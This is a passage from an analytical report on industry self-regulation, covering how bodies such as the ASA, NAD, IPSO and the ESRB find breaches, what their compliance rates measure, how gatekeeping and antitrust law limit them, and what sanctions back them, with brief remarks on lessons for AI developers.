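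Both sides made free-speech arguments. Guy Black, who had chaired the funding body that excluded Northern & Shell, said section 40 would "hold a gun to the head of the free, independent press". Article 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, called the loss of the incentives a blow to the press's accountability to the public. The Commons culture committee had suggested a compromise that would bring into effect only the half of the section that protected members. Ministers later defeated an amendment along those lines. The Media Act 2024 repealed section 40 from 24 July 2024, before any court had applied it.

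A smaller incentive to join remains. Since 2015, members of a recognised regulator have been exempt in media cases from exemplary damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. Such awards are rare, and no large national newspaper has joined Impress to avoid them. In June 2026 the Press Recognition Panel proposed linking publishers' special legal privileges, and any future right to prominence online, to membership of a recognised regulator. Its *PRP statement on the Government’s Media Green Paper* (2026) presents this as a fair exchange, of the kind that public service broadcasters already accept.

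### Refusing to carry the product

The ASA doesn't need an advertiser's consent. British broadcasters' Ofcom licences require them to follow ASA rulings. If the ASA bans a television commercial, no channel can keep showing it, even if the advertiser has never paid the levy and disagrees with the ruling. Newspapers, magazines, poster companies and cinemas have no such licence duty, but their trade associations belong to CAP, which sends out alerts asking them to refuse space to an advertiser that won't comply. An advertiser that leaves its trade association still needs these media to carry its advertisements.

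Video games work much the same way. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo decide which games run on their consoles, and in North America they require an ESRB rating. Most large retailers won't stock an unrated game. A small studio that has never dealt with the ESRB still has to submit its game if it wants a console release.

The console makers also refuse games with the strictest rating, "Adults Only", which gives the rating more force than a label alone. In 2007 the ESRB gave that rating to the violent game Manhunt 2. Its publisher suspended the release and edited the game until it earned a lower rating. But a studio can sell a PC game by download without any rating, because no console maker controls the PC.

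The ASA has a similar gap on companies' own websites, which it has covered since 2011. When the posture-belt company makes its claim on its own home page, no publisher can refuse to run it. The ASA can name the company on a public list, buy search advertisements that lead people to the ruling, and ask search engines to drop the company's paid links. These measures drive customers away, but the claim stays up unless the company or Trading Standards acts.

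A newspaper's advertising staff can recognise a banned advertisement. Social media platforms are gatekeepers too, but they sell space by automated auction to huge numbers of advertisers, and a rejected advertiser can sometimes open another account. Influencer advertising often bypasses this sale because the brand pays the influencer to post the advertisement. The ASA found that 57% of influencer advertising followed its disclosure rules and 34% carried no disclosure, according to the law firm RPC's summary, *ASA & CAP 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

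In 2022 and 2023, the ASA tested a set of Intermediary and Platform Principles with ten companies, including Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok. The companies agreed to tell advertisers about the code, require compliance in their terms, and help keep age-restricted advertising away from children. They also agreed that, when the ASA asks, they would act against advertisers who persistently break the rules. RPC reported in June that the ASA had since brought in more platforms and expected to formalise the scheme in 2026.

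The principles are voluntary, so the platforms that act as gatekeepers for advertisers can themselves leave. A television channel that ignores the ASA puts its licence at risk, but a platform that drops out of the principles would face mainly bad publicity. Gatekeeping can also be unfair to advertisers. In the Tax Returned case, Facebook removed an advertisement at CAP's request before the company had any hearing. Because gatekeeping binds firms without their consent, it needs better safeguards for them than a membership scheme does.

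### Hollywood's seal

The film industry had the tightest gatekeeping of all, but later lost it. From 1934, films needed a seal from the studios' association certifying that they met the Production Code, the industry's rules on sex, crime and other subjects. The biggest studios owned many of the best cinemas in American cities and agreed not to show films without the seal, so independent producers, who needed those screens, had to obey the code too.

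In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against the studios in an antitrust case, and over the following years they had to sell their cinemas. The new owners could book whatever sold tickets. The effect showed in 1953, when the association refused a seal to Otto Preminger's The Moon Is Blue, a mild comedy whose characters talk openly about virginity and seduction. The Legion of Decency condemned the film too, but United Artists, a distributor that had never owned a cinema chain, released it anyway. Although some states and cities banned it, enough cinemas showed it to make it a hit.

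United Artists suffered so little that two years later it again released a film without a seal, Preminger's The Man with the Golden Arm. The film was about a heroin addict, and the code banned stories about drug addiction. United Artists left the association over the dispute, major cinema chains showed the film, and in 1956 the association changed the code to allow such stories. In 1959 Some Like It Hot also did very well without a seal. The association kept the code until 1968, when it replaced it with age ratings.

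Changing tastes and wider free-speech rights for films also weakened the code. But the association's rules were no weaker in 1953 than in 1940. It had lost control of the screens, so a distributor could ignore it and still make money.

### The antitrust limit

The Hollywood case points to a wider problem, because gatekeepers that act together can break competition law. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A shop that decides for itself not to stock unrated games runs little legal risk, but rival shops that agree to refuse them run a much greater one. A good motive may not protect them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1941 against dress manufacturers who jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and in 1978 against engineers who said that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

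American broadcasters ran into trouble under this law over their second code, adopted in 1952, which covered programmes and advertising. It limited the minutes of commercials in each hour and barred advertisers from promoting two or more unrelated products in a commercial shorter than a minute. The Justice Department sued in 1979, arguing that such limits kept airtime scarce and so raised its price. In 1982 a federal judge found the rule on short commercials illegal because it made small advertisers buy more time than they needed. The broadcasters' association settled that year and abandoned its code.

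The code's limit on commercials, which viewers had probably liked, ended, and so did its rules on programme content, which the lawsuit had never attacked. According to Newton and Martha Minow in *Social Media Companies Should Pursue Serious Self-Supervision — Soon*, the experience discouraged broadcasters from regulating themselves, and stations began to air some advertisements that the old code would have kept out. Newton Minow chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, in the early 1960s. Both Minows argue for more self-regulation, so they have a reason to stress the harm the lawsuit did, but they accept that industry codes must comply with antitrust law or get an exemption from it.

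A lawsuit can end a self-regulatory scheme long before a court rules on the case. The World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to agree on common definitions of harmful content, so that brands could avoid advertising beside it. In July 2024 a Republican-led committee of the House of Representatives accused GARM of organising boycotts of conservative media. The next month X, formerly Twitter, sued the federation and several advertisers, claiming that they had conspired to withhold billions of dollars in advertising. The federation denied wrongdoing but closed GARM within days, saying that the case had drained its limited resources. Even a weak claim could have had this effect, since GARM was a small non-profit project and defending an antitrust case is very expensive.

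US regulators then added restrictions of their own. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic only on the condition that the merged company not agree with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. The company, the largest advertising group in the world in 2026, is still bound by this condition. Individual clients can still choose where their own advertisements appear.

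Antitrust law does not ban industry codes in general. Minow and Minow report that the FTC encourages self-regulation, including the alcohol industry's marketing codes. Rules that label a product, or that each firm applies for itself, carry much less antitrust risk than agreements to limit output or withhold business. Congress can permit the riskier agreements, as it did in 1990 when it gave television companies three years of antitrust protection to work out joint guidelines on violence. Without such protection, rivals that want to bind each other, including AI developers, have to accept some legal risk.

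## How breaches are found and what compliance rates measure

A gatekeeper can refuse an advertisement only after somebody notices that it breaks the rules. Self-regulatory bodies rely mostly on the public, competitors or their own staff to notice breaches, and each group misses different ones. A published compliance rate therefore reflects only the breaches that somebody found.

### Complaints, competitors and monitoring

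IPSO relies mainly on complaints from the public to find breaches. Anyone can complain that a story is significantly inaccurate, but on most other matters, such as privacy or harassment, the complaint normally has to come from the person affected. A group that represents affected people can complain if the breach is significant and the case matters to the public. In December 2022 The Sun published a column by Jeremy Clarkson about the Duchess of Sussex, and more than 25,000 people complained. IPSO took up the complaints of two charities, the Fawcett Society and the WILDE Foundation, and ruled six months later that the column had discriminated against the duchess because of her sex.

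Relying on complaints works when victims can see what a newspaper has done. Most victims of phone hacking did not know that reporters had listened to their messages, so they could not complain. Publishers also send IPSO annual statements about their compliance, but a newsroom that hid its methods from the public would be unlikely to describe them there.

The number of complaints also depends more on audience size than on the number of breaches. According to the ASA's *2025 complaints and cases in context*, people made 15,137 complaints about 3,840 television cases that year, about four per case, and 20,728 complaints about 18,077 online cases. Yet the ASA investigated only 71 of the 4,276 broadcast cases it resolved, compared with 3,124 of the 21,253 other cases. Clearcast, which works for the broadcasters, vets nearly all television commercials before they air, so television ads probably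 break the rules less often than online ads, even though they draw far more complaints per case.

A complaints system the size of the ASA's could not rule on every misleading claim on the internet. In 2025 the ASA resolved complaints about 25,397 advertisements and investigated 3,177 of them. It opened formal investigations into 383 and upheld complaints in 279 of those, in whole or in part. A formal investigation cost £1,227 on average, against £62 for a case that needed no further inquiry, according to the ASA's *Performance against our 2025 objectives*.

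NAD depends mostly on competitors to bring cases. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026), from NAD's parent organisation, reports 143 outcomes for the year. Competitors brought 106 of these cases, NAD opened 34 through its own monitoring, and public-interest groups brought three. Consumers brought none, although NAD's rules allow them to bring cases.

Competitors have the money and expertise to test claims that customers can't check, such as how well a mouthwash whitens teeth or where a phone can send texts by satellite, and they watch the market constantly at their own expense. But because they have to pay to file, they look mainly where they are losing sales. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, which make the best-known weight-loss injections, brought nine of the cases from 2025, all against clinics and pharmacies selling compounded versions, which pharmacists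 prepare themselves. Patients may well have benefited from these cases, but that was not why the companies brought them.

Competitors also have little reason to object to an exaggeration that the whole industry shares, and a company that files a challenge can expect one in return. GuruNanda and Oral Essentials, which both sell mouthwash and whitening products, each had a case against the other in 2025. A handful of firms that all depend on the same claims could easily end up not challenging each other.

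The ASA has moved furthest towards finding breaches itself. In 2012 it spent 5% of its regulatory resources on proactive work and 67% on complaints. By the end of 2025 the shares were 45% and 38%, according to the ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*. Its Active Ad Monitoring system collects online advertisements in bulk, and AI software flags the ones that may break a rule. Staff review the flagged advertisements and decide what to do, and their findings go back into the system. The ASA and CAP got 33,903 advertisements changed or withdrawn in 2024, 94% of them through proactive work with this system and 6% through complaints, according to their *Annual Report 2024*.

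Monitoring is also incomplete, because the ASA can scan only the ads it can access. Much of its access to paid online advertising comes through libraries that the platforms run, and in 2025 it counted as an achievement multi-year commitments from Google and Meta to improve that access. The companies that sell the ad space therefore influence how well the ASA can inspect the ads.

### Why the ASA's total fell

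The ASA's system processed 59.6 million advertisements and possible advertisements in 2025, more than twice the 28 million in 2024. But the number of advertisements the ASA got changed or removed fell by a third, from 33,903 to 22,383.

The ASA's performance report does not explain the fall, but its figures imply that about four-fifths of it was in advertisements for prescription-only medicines, which British law forbids companies to advertise to the public. These made up all but 399 of the 2025 total. The 399 were 84% fewer than the year before, which implies about 2,500 in 2024, so the number for medicines must have fallen from roughly 31,400 to 22,000.

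The rest seems to come from the end of a burst of work on other products. The ASA's *Mid-year report 2025* (2025) gives 197 non-medicine changes for the first half of 2025, down 91% from a year earlier. That implies about 2,200 in the first half of 2024 and only a few hundred in the second. The number stayed low in the second half of 2025, at 202.

This makes the total a poor guide to whether advertising is getting better or worse. It depends heavily on which sector the ASA decides to pursue, and one sweep through the websites of a single type of clinic can add thousands. In 2024, 84% of the changes were to unpaid material, mostly claims on companies' own websites and social media accounts. Dividing 22,383 by 59.6 million also doesn't show that only 0.04% of advertisements break the code, because the software looks for known problems in chosen sectors and does not test every advertisement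 against every rule.

### Hot Coffee

The ESRB rates video games before release, when no customer or competitor has seen them, so it has to rely on what the publisher discloses. In 2004 it rated Rockstar Games' Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas "Mature", for players aged 17 and over. The raters never saw a crude interactive sex scene that the developers had blocked players from reaching but left in the game's files.

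In June 2005 a Dutch programmer, Patrick Wildenborg, released a modification called Hot Coffee that unlocked a hidden sex scene in the PC version of Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas. Players soon found the same scene on the console discs. Rockstar, the game's publisher, at first blamed hackers. The ESRB, the industry's ratings board, investigated and concluded that the scene had been on the discs all along. On 20 July it changed the rating to "Adults Only", nine months after the game went on sale. Large retailers stopped selling the game, and Take-Two, Rockstar's parent company, had to produce a version without the scene.

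The ESRB then changed its rules, and publishers must now disclose any relevant content on the disc, including content players are not supposed to reach, or remove it before release. The FTC accused Take-Two and Rockstar of deceiving buyers, and in 2006 the companies settled by agreeing to set up a system for reviewing everything in a game before submitting it for a rating.

The new rule gave publishers a good reason to search their own files, but it did not give the raters a way to find what a publisher misses or conceals. In 2006 the ESRB raised the rating of another game, The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion, after its release. The ESRB said the finished game was bloodier than the material its publisher, Bethesda, had submitted, and that a modification could expose a topless character. Bethesda denied holding anything back. The ESRB tests some games after they go on sale, but in the Hot Coffee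 case a hobbyist found the problem first. This weakness would matter more with an AI model, because its developer may not know everything the model can do.

### What the headline rates count

Advertising bodies commonly report that nearly all firms comply with their decisions. Britain's ASA enforced the outcome of 96% of its formal investigations in 2025, against a target of 97%. New Zealand's own Advertising Standards Authority reported 99% industry compliance with its decisions in its *ASA 2024 Annual Report*. In *Stopping COVID-19 Fraud and Price Gouging*, Engle (2022) told a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of NAD's parent organisation that over 95% of companies take part in NAD's process and comply with its recommendations.

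| Body | Published rate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ASA, UK (2025) | 96% | Breaches that never reached a formal investigation |
| Advertising Standards Authority, New Zealand (2024) | 99% | Advertisements that nobody complained about |
| NAD, US (as of 2022) | Over 95% | Claims that neither a challenger nor NAD took up |

These rates are based on few advertisements. If the British figure refers to the 279 advertisements against which the ASA upheld complaints, about 11 went uncorrected. The New Zealand authority considered complaints about 206 advertisements in 2024, accepted 100 for review and asked for changes to 62% of those. Its compliance rate was 98% in 2025, when 95 of the 124 advertisements it accepted for review were changed or taken down, according to StopPress' *ASA releases Annual Report 2025*. With so few advertisements, one advertiser's refusal moves the rate by a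 percentage point or more, so the fall from 99% to 98% probably doesn't reflect a real change in compliance.

NAD's definition is stricter in one respect, because companies that refuse to take part count against it, but its compliance rate is less certain. *NAD Expands Its Referral Processes to Include Attorneys General*, an article by the law firm Olshan, gives a "reported" rate of 97%. The 2025 case list marks 12 of the 143 outcomes "RTG", apparently for "referred to government", the step NAD takes when companies refuse to take part or to comply. That is about 8%, so on this rough count the 2025 rate would be nearer 92% than 95%.

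Refusals seem to have risen recently after several quiet years. NAD referred an average of 12 cases a year from 2013 to 2020 and five a year from 2021 to 2024, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025). In 2024 it referred nine cases to the FTC, and two of those advertisers then returned to the process. Two-thirds of the referrals in 2017 and 2018 involved advertisers that had never taken part before, NAD attorney Alexander Goldman found in an article republished by BBB National Programs. The 2025 referrals, however, include a claim by T-Mobile, one of the most frequent participants in NAD cases.

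"Comply" can also mean only that an advertiser agreed to make the recommended changes, because NAD closes a case at that point, according to BBB National Programs' website. It is then largely up to the competitor that complained to check whether the advertiser made them. Competitors' challenges accounted for 23 of the 24 compliance cases NAD closed in 2025. When NAD starts a case itself, there may be no competitor checking afterward.

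### A compliance rate of 97.5%

Suppose 1,000 advertisements are running and 300 of them break the code. The regulator learns of 40 of the 300 and rules against all 40, and 39 of the advertisers correct their claims. The regulator can truthfully publish a compliance rate of 97.5%, but 261 of the 1,000 advertisements still break the code. The breach prevalence, meaning the share of all conduct covered by the rules that breaks them, has fallen from 30% to 26%.

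The link between the two figures is the share of breaches that the regulator finds. Write *p* for the original prevalence, *d* for the share of breaches found and *c* for the compliance rate. The prevalence afterwards is:

*p* × (1 − *d* × *c*)

In the example, *p* is 0.30, *d* is 40 out of 300, or about 0.133, and *c* is 0.975, which gives a prevalence of 26.1%. If the last advertiser also complied, the compliance rate would rise to 100%, but the prevalence would fall only to 26.0%. If the regulator instead found 80 breaches, with the same compliance rate, the prevalence would fall to 22.2%. A regulator that already has a high compliance rate can therefore reduce prevalence much more by finding more breaches than by getting the last few advertisers to comply.

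The formula leaves out deterrence, which may be the largest benefit of a ruling. An advertiser that reads about a ruling against a competitor may drop a similar claim, and neither figure would capture the ruling's influence. It also leaves out replacement, since a company can obey a ruling one month and publish a different misleading claim the next. To measure both effects, somebody has to check a sample of all advertisements and repeat the check later.

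Even a prevalence figure depends on the denominator the regulator chooses. A 2024 ASA report describes a test of whether advertisements for products such as alcohol and gambling were reaching children. The ASA created simulated web users, including two children, and recorded 82,657 times that a website or YouTube channel popular with under-18s showed one of them an advertisement. Only 133 of these, or 0.16%, were age-restricted advertisements shown to a child or to a profile of unknown age. But the 82,657 include advertisements for every kind of product. The share of age-restricted advertisements that reached those profiles must be higher, and a parent would probably care more about that share.

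### Measured prevalence in advertising

The ASA's best result was with airlines. Its monitoring had found many of them describing flights as "sustainable" or "eco-friendly" without enough evidence. After a series of rulings and talks with the industry, the ASA checked about 140,000 airline advertisements in April 2024 and found five that broke the rules. This is strong evidence that most airlines stopped making such claims, including those that had not lost a case. But the result covers one type of claim by a small group of large companies, and the ASA did not publish a comparable rate from before the rulings.

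CAP published a before-and-after comparison for weight-loss medicines. From February 2025 it tracked paid online advertisements from 30 pharmacies and clinics, and it later added 14 advertisers. CAP (2026) estimates that 7% of the advertisements were likely to break the rules at the start. That share fell to 4% after a formal warning to the industry in April and to 1% after a second in September. It stayed at 1% through January 2026, even as the number of advertisements grew. Only one of the 46 companies CAP contacted failed to respond.

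Those percentages understate the problem. CAP found at least one likely breach by 38 of the 44 advertisers it monitored, even though most of their advertising was acceptable. The exercise also covered only paid advertisements, and companies' own websites may be worse. Ireland's advertising regulator checked 123 websites for promotion of prescription-only medicines and found it on 79 (64%), according to the Advertising Standards Authority's *Recent Complaint Decisions*. After the regulator contacted the 79 advertisers, 66 changed their sites and 13 faced investigation.

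The ASA's worst measured result is in influencer advertising. It collected 50,000 pieces of content from 509 British accounts on Instagram and TikTok, and its staff checked a sample of those its software had flagged as advertising. About a third of the sample had no label at all, and 57% followed the disclosure rules. That was up from 35% in 2021, although the earlier study covered only Instagram. This market has thousands of advertisers, who can be individuals, so a ruling against one influencer probably deters the others much less than a ruling against one airline deters other airlines.

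### Undercover shoppers

The best long-run evidence on film and game ratings comes from the FTC. From 2000 it sent unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 to try to buy entertainment that the industry itself had rated as unsuitable for them. No federal law stopped shops from selling to them, so the surveys tested whether shops kept a voluntary promise. The figures are the share of attempts that succeeded.

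| Survey published | Games rated Mature | Cinema tickets for R-rated films | R-rated films on DVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 46% | Not tested |
| 2003 | 69% | 36% | 81% |
| 2006 | 42% | 39% | 71% |
| 2008 | 20% | 35% | 47% |
| 2011 | 13% | 33% | 38% |
| 2013 | 13% | 24% | 30% |

In 2000, game ratings barely affected what teenagers could buy. By 2011, almost nine in ten attempts by young shoppers to buy games rated above their age failed. Neither the ratings system nor the retailers' promises would have revealed the earlier failure, because the games were correctly labeled throughout.

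The surveys don't show exactly why games overtook films. Many of the same chains sold both games and DVDs, so a general improvement in shop training would not explain the gap. Games were under heavier political pressure, especially after Hot Coffee, and several states passed laws against selling violent games to minors, though courts blocked them. From the mid-2000s the ESRB also worked with large retailers on a scheme with its own undercover checks. When the Supreme Court struck down California's law in 2011, the majority cited the FTC's findings as evidence that the voluntary system worked. The improvement the industry had brought about in shops therefore helped it avoid a statute.

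These results apply to shop counters, where a cashier can ask for identification, and provide little evidence about downloads, which now make up most game sales.

### Alcohol and children's food

Reviews of alcohol advertising codes are much less encouraging. *Industry Self-Regulation of Alcohol Marketing* (Noel, Babor and Robaina, 2017) reviewed 96 publications on the content of alcohol marketing and who sees it. All 19 studies that tested advertisements against a specific code found content that could harm young people, as did all 25 more general studies of content. Young people's exposure had risen over time, even though companies were more closely following their rules on where to advertise.

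Those two trends are compatible because the rules permit some underage exposure. The American alcohol industry's placement standard long allowed an advertisement wherever at least 70% of the audience was of legal drinking age. A beer company could therefore comply while advertising during a programme with a million viewers, 300,000 of them under 21. The FTC reported in 2014 that 93% of the placements it checked had met the standard. A high compliance rate shows that companies followed the rule, but the rule may allow most of what it was supposed to prevent.

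Content rules raise a different problem, because people disagree about what breaks them. Babor and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the US Beer Institute's Self-Regulation Code*, asked 15 public health professionals to rate 289 beer commercials aired during college basketball broadcasts. They found violations in 35% to 74% of the commercials, depending on the version of the code and the scoring method. The raters often objected to content that might appeal to people under 21 or that linked beer to social success, though a brewer's lawyer would probably have approved many of the same commercials.

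The ASA reached a very different figure for Britain in 2025. It assessed nearly 6,000 paid online advertisements for alcohol and related products, and 96% appeared to comply. The studies do not contradict each other, because Britain has different rules and online advertisements are often simple offers with a picture of a bottle. The figure also depends on the ASA's method. Large language models screened the advertisements and experts reviewed those the models flagged, so any breach the models missed would count as compliance. Results were worse for alcohol-free products, where 48% of advertisements raised possible problems, many because they did not state the alcohol content clearly.

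The division is sharpest in research on food advertising to children. *The Impact of Initiatives to Limit the Advertising of Food and Beverage Products to Children* (Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein, 2013) reviewed studies from several countries conducted after governments and companies had adopted restrictions. Peer-reviewed research found that children still saw a great deal of advertising for unhealthy food, while industry-sponsored reports found very high adherence to the voluntary codes.

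The two groups were mostly measuring different things. The industry's reports measured whether each company had kept its own pledge, while the academic studies measured what children saw. Under the main American scheme, which NAD's parent organisation also runs, companies at first set their own nutritional criteria. The pledges applied to programmes with a large share of young children in the audience, so a cereal advertisement during a family film could fall outside them. Bias may also explain some of the gap, since both sides had an interest in the result. Lobstein worked for an international association of obesity researchers that wanted tighter rules.

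*Evaluating Industry Self-Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer, 2015) tested the American scheme against its purpose by rating the nutritional quality of foods advertised to children on television. It found no significant improvement after the scheme began, and in 2013, 80.5% of the foods were in the poorest nutritional category. The companies could accurately report near-perfect compliance at the same time.

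### What the better results have in common

The rules that worked best were ones a cashier or a piece of software could apply. A shop can ask for proof of age, and a pharmacy can leave the name of a medicine out of an advertisement. No equally simple test shows whether a beer commercial appeals too strongly to a 19-year-old, so a company can argue over each case while its advertisement keeps running.

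The firms were also few and easy to trace. CAP could follow 44 advertisers of weight-loss medicines one by one, and the FTC could name the retail chains that sold to children. That was never possible with influencers. Brewers and cereal makers are just as easy to find, but they or their trade associations had written rules they could keep without changing much. Having a few large members makes a code easier to enforce, but it also helps those members agree on a weak one.

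Repeated measurement also helped because the FTC used broadly the same test for 13 years, so retailers knew that their failures would become public. The FTC is outside the industry, which protected its results from suspicion. The ASA measures its own sector, but publishing the influencer figures makes its good results on airlines more believable. An industry body that releases only compliance rates has not earned the same trust.

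The ASA's successes should be read with some caution, because it tends to measure compliance in sectors where it has just taken action. Advertisers may behave best while they know the ASA is watching, and compliance in sectors it has never swept could be closer to that of the Irish websites. CAP also had help in bringing the weight-loss advertisers into line. The medicines regulator and the General Pharmaceutical Council, which can strike a pharmacy off its register, co-wrote the warnings sent to the pharmacies.

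## Sanctions and the public authority behind them

The ASA, NAD and IPSO all begin by publishing a decision, and most firms comply. The three bodies differ in what they can do to a firm that refuses, and in whether a court or agency will step in when their own measures fail.

### The ASA's ladder

The ASA published 298 rulings in 2025. When its Council upholds a complaint, staff ask the advertiser for a written assurance that it will withdraw or change the advertisement. If the advertiser gives no assurance, staff refer it to CAP's compliance team, which normally allows only 24 more hours because the advertiser could already put its case during the investigation. If the advertisement is still running in third-party space after that, the team can tell the platform or publisher to take it down, normally without warning the advertiser again. Asking the Independent Reviewer to look at the ruling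 does not usually delay these steps, which CAP set out in procedures dated January 2025.

CAP also acts without a ruling when it considers a breach "clear-cut", meaning that the rule and the advertisement cannot reasonably be read another way. One of its examples is an online shop that quotes consumer prices without VAT. The advertiser usually gets two to five working days, or about four weeks if CAP has sent a warning to a whole sector. The advertiser can argue its case to three successive levels of CAP staff, but the case need not go to the Council.

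The Tax Returned case arose from this shortcut, and the High Court's judgment leaves the shortcut's future in doubt. Under the 2025 procedures, most advertisers are supposed to get a warning and a chance to reply, which Tax Returned says it never got in 2024. But better notice would not resolve the judge's other objection, that a single body writes, applies and enforces the rules.

Next, CAP's member organisations can withdraw trading privileges, such as Royal Mail's bulk-post discount, without which a direct-mail campaign may not be profitable. CAP can also require persistent offenders to submit their advertisements for checking before publication, and the poster industry can impose such checks for two years. These measures only hurt firms that use the medium in question, so withdrawing the postal discount would not affect a company that sells through its own website and Instagram.

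Public authorities decide whether to impose the most serious sanctions. According to the ASA's *Trading Standards referrals*, the ASA chooses which advertisers to refer, and Trading Standards then decides independently whether to investigate. Trading Standards can take a company to court, which the ASA cannot. These referrals cover misleading advertising, so a truthful but grossly offensive advertisement may never be referred. Industry-specific regulators fill part of the gap, and the ASA and CAP count the Gambling Commission and the medicines regulator among their backstops. In broadcasting, the ASA can refer a channel to Ofcom, which can fine it or, in the worst cases, revoke its licence.

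Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Received an adverse ASA decision* warns advertisers that the CMA might follow up an ASA ruling. It also describes bad publicity as the ASA's primary sanction and calls the amount unpredictable, since a ruling published on a busy news day may get no attention.

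The ASA names the advertisers it has referred to Trading Standards, but its performance report for 2025 gives no total. The report does count 169 scam alerts, but these warn platforms about fraudulent advertisements and have little to do with companies that defy a ruling. The number of referrals must be small, because the ASA's 96% enforcement rate leaves only about a dozen formal cases a year unresolved. Referrals may be rare because the threat works, or because the ASA sees little point in sending cases to local councils, whose Trading Standards teams lost much of their staff in the 2010s. A count of referrals and their outcomes, which the American system has, would help to show which explanation is right.

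### What the FTC does with NAD's referrals

NAD has fewer levels of sanction. It recommends changes to an advertisement, and the losing side can appeal to a five-member panel of the National Advertising Review Board, drawn from advertisers, advertising agencies and universities. The board heard eight appeals in 2025 and upheld NAD's decision every time, according to BBB National Programs. If an advertiser refuses to take part or to comply, NAD issues a press release, refers the case to the FTC or another government agency, and reports the advertisement to platforms. The FTC, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive practices, is not bound by NAD's recommendation and makes its own assessment.

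The American advertisers' trade association, ANA (2019), counted 65 referrals in 664 decisions from 2010 to 2016, about one in ten. Mary Engle, who then ran the FTC's advertising division and later joined NAD's parent organisation, broke down the outcomes of 50 referrals made between January 2011 and August 2016. Her percentages, reported in the law firm Kelley Drye's *FTC Associate Director for Advertising Practices Elucidates the Commission's Handling of Referrals*, total 98%.

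| What happened after the referral | Share of the 50 |
|---|---|
| Company went back to NAD on the FTC's recommendation | 22% |
| FTC staff took no action, or the outcome is unclear | 22% |
| FTC staff resolved the matter without an investigation | 20% |
| FTC staff were still reviewing it | 14% |
| FTC opened a formal investigation and later closed it | 8% |
| Matter related to an existing FTC investigation or lawsuit | 8% |
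| FTC took enforcement action | 2% |
| FTC took no action because of other litigation | 2% |

The enforcement figure of 2% represents a single case, probably that of COORGA Nutraceuticals, which sold a supplement that it said would get rid of grey hair. NAD referred the company in December 2013, the FTC sued in May 2015, and by September 2016 the defendants had agreed to pay $391,335. Advertisers therefore had little reason to expect a referral to end in court, and the one company that lost had almost three years between referral and judgment.

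But a referral is meant to get the advertisement changed, and the FTC did much better on that measure. An article by a NAD attorney, which BBB National Programs republished, covers 38 referrals from 2015 to 2018 that the FTC had closed. In 27 of them (71%), the advertiser either went back to NAD (13) or changed or dropped its claims (14). The FTC investigated and closed another three, and took no action on eight. The count leaves out cases that were still open or outside the FTC's jurisdiction, and the attorney had a professional interest in making referrals sound alarming. It still fits Engle's figures reasonably well.

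Advertisers often acted quickly after a referral to the FTC. In May 2018 NAD referred the kitchen brand Cuisinart's claim to be "The Most Trusted Name in the Kitchen", and two months later its owner had agreed to drop the claim. The Coldest Water, which had ignored NAD, was co-operating within about a month of its referral, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Happens When NAD Refers a Matter to the FTC*. A call from a federal lawyer was apparently enough to persuade them. Investigations are expensive to answer even for a company that expects to win, and an FTC order can bind a firm for 20 years.

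Some companies have defied NAD without facing FTC action. ConsumerTrack, which advertised a "Free Credit Score", refused to take part in a NAD case, and the FTC declined to act in April 2020. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's April Closing Letters* quotes the agency's reasons as including "resource allocation and enforcement priorities". NAD tells advertisers that its referrals get priority treatment, but this evidently does not guarantee action.

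The Doskocil Manufacturing case is more awkward for NAD. The company advertised its cat-litter pans as having built-in antimicrobial protection. It lost at NAD and on appeal and promised to comply, but the appeal board then found that it had not. The FTC still took no action, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's January Closing Letters*. The FTC notes on its website that it can return to such matters.

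### T-Mobile and AT&T test the system

The companies in those cases were mostly small or new to NAD. In 2025 two of the largest advertisers in the United States, both regular users of the system, showed how far a firm could defy it with little penalty.

Verizon challenged T-Mobile's claim that families could save 20% by switching. T-Mobile lost at the National Advertising Division (NAD), appealed to the National Advertising Review Board, lost again and said it would comply. Verizon complained that the new advertisements gave the same impression, the board agreed, and in October 2025 T-Mobile promised a second time to comply. Its next version offered savings of "up to 20%", with a disclaimer about built-in benefits. In January 2026 the board concluded that T-Mobile had not made a genuine attempt to comply and decided to refer it to the Federal Trade Commission. T-Mobile then said it would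 ask NAD to reopen the case and look at new evidence, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations* (2026).

Verizon went to court instead, as Android Authority's *Verizon is suing T-Mobile for perceived false advertising* (2026) reported in February. Courts are also a public backstop, and a rich competitor can sue without waiting for the FTC. Consumers who overpaid because of a misleading claim can rarely do the same in practice.

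AT&T ran an advertisement that tallied NAD's findings against T-Mobile, although NAD's rules forbid companies from using its decisions in promotions. NAD sent a cease-and-desist letter, and AT&T sued NAD's parent organisation, arguing that it had never signed anything binding it to the rules. In December 2025 the organisation withdrew the letter and its objection to networks airing the advertisement, and AT&T dropped the suit. A T-Mobile spokesperson, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit* (2025), said AT&T had threatened to "bury them in endless, expensive litigation".

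T-Mobile had its own stake in the matter. It had cited AT&T's lawsuit as its reason for refusing to take part in another case, about the capacity of its 5G network, and NAD referred it to the FTC and state attorneys general for refusing (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Will Refer T-Mobile to the Federal Trade Commission*, 2025). But T-Mobile's remark about litigation describes a real weakness, because a non-profit body that relies on consent cannot easily afford a long lawsuit against one of its largest users, even if it would probably win.

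### IPSO's unused fine

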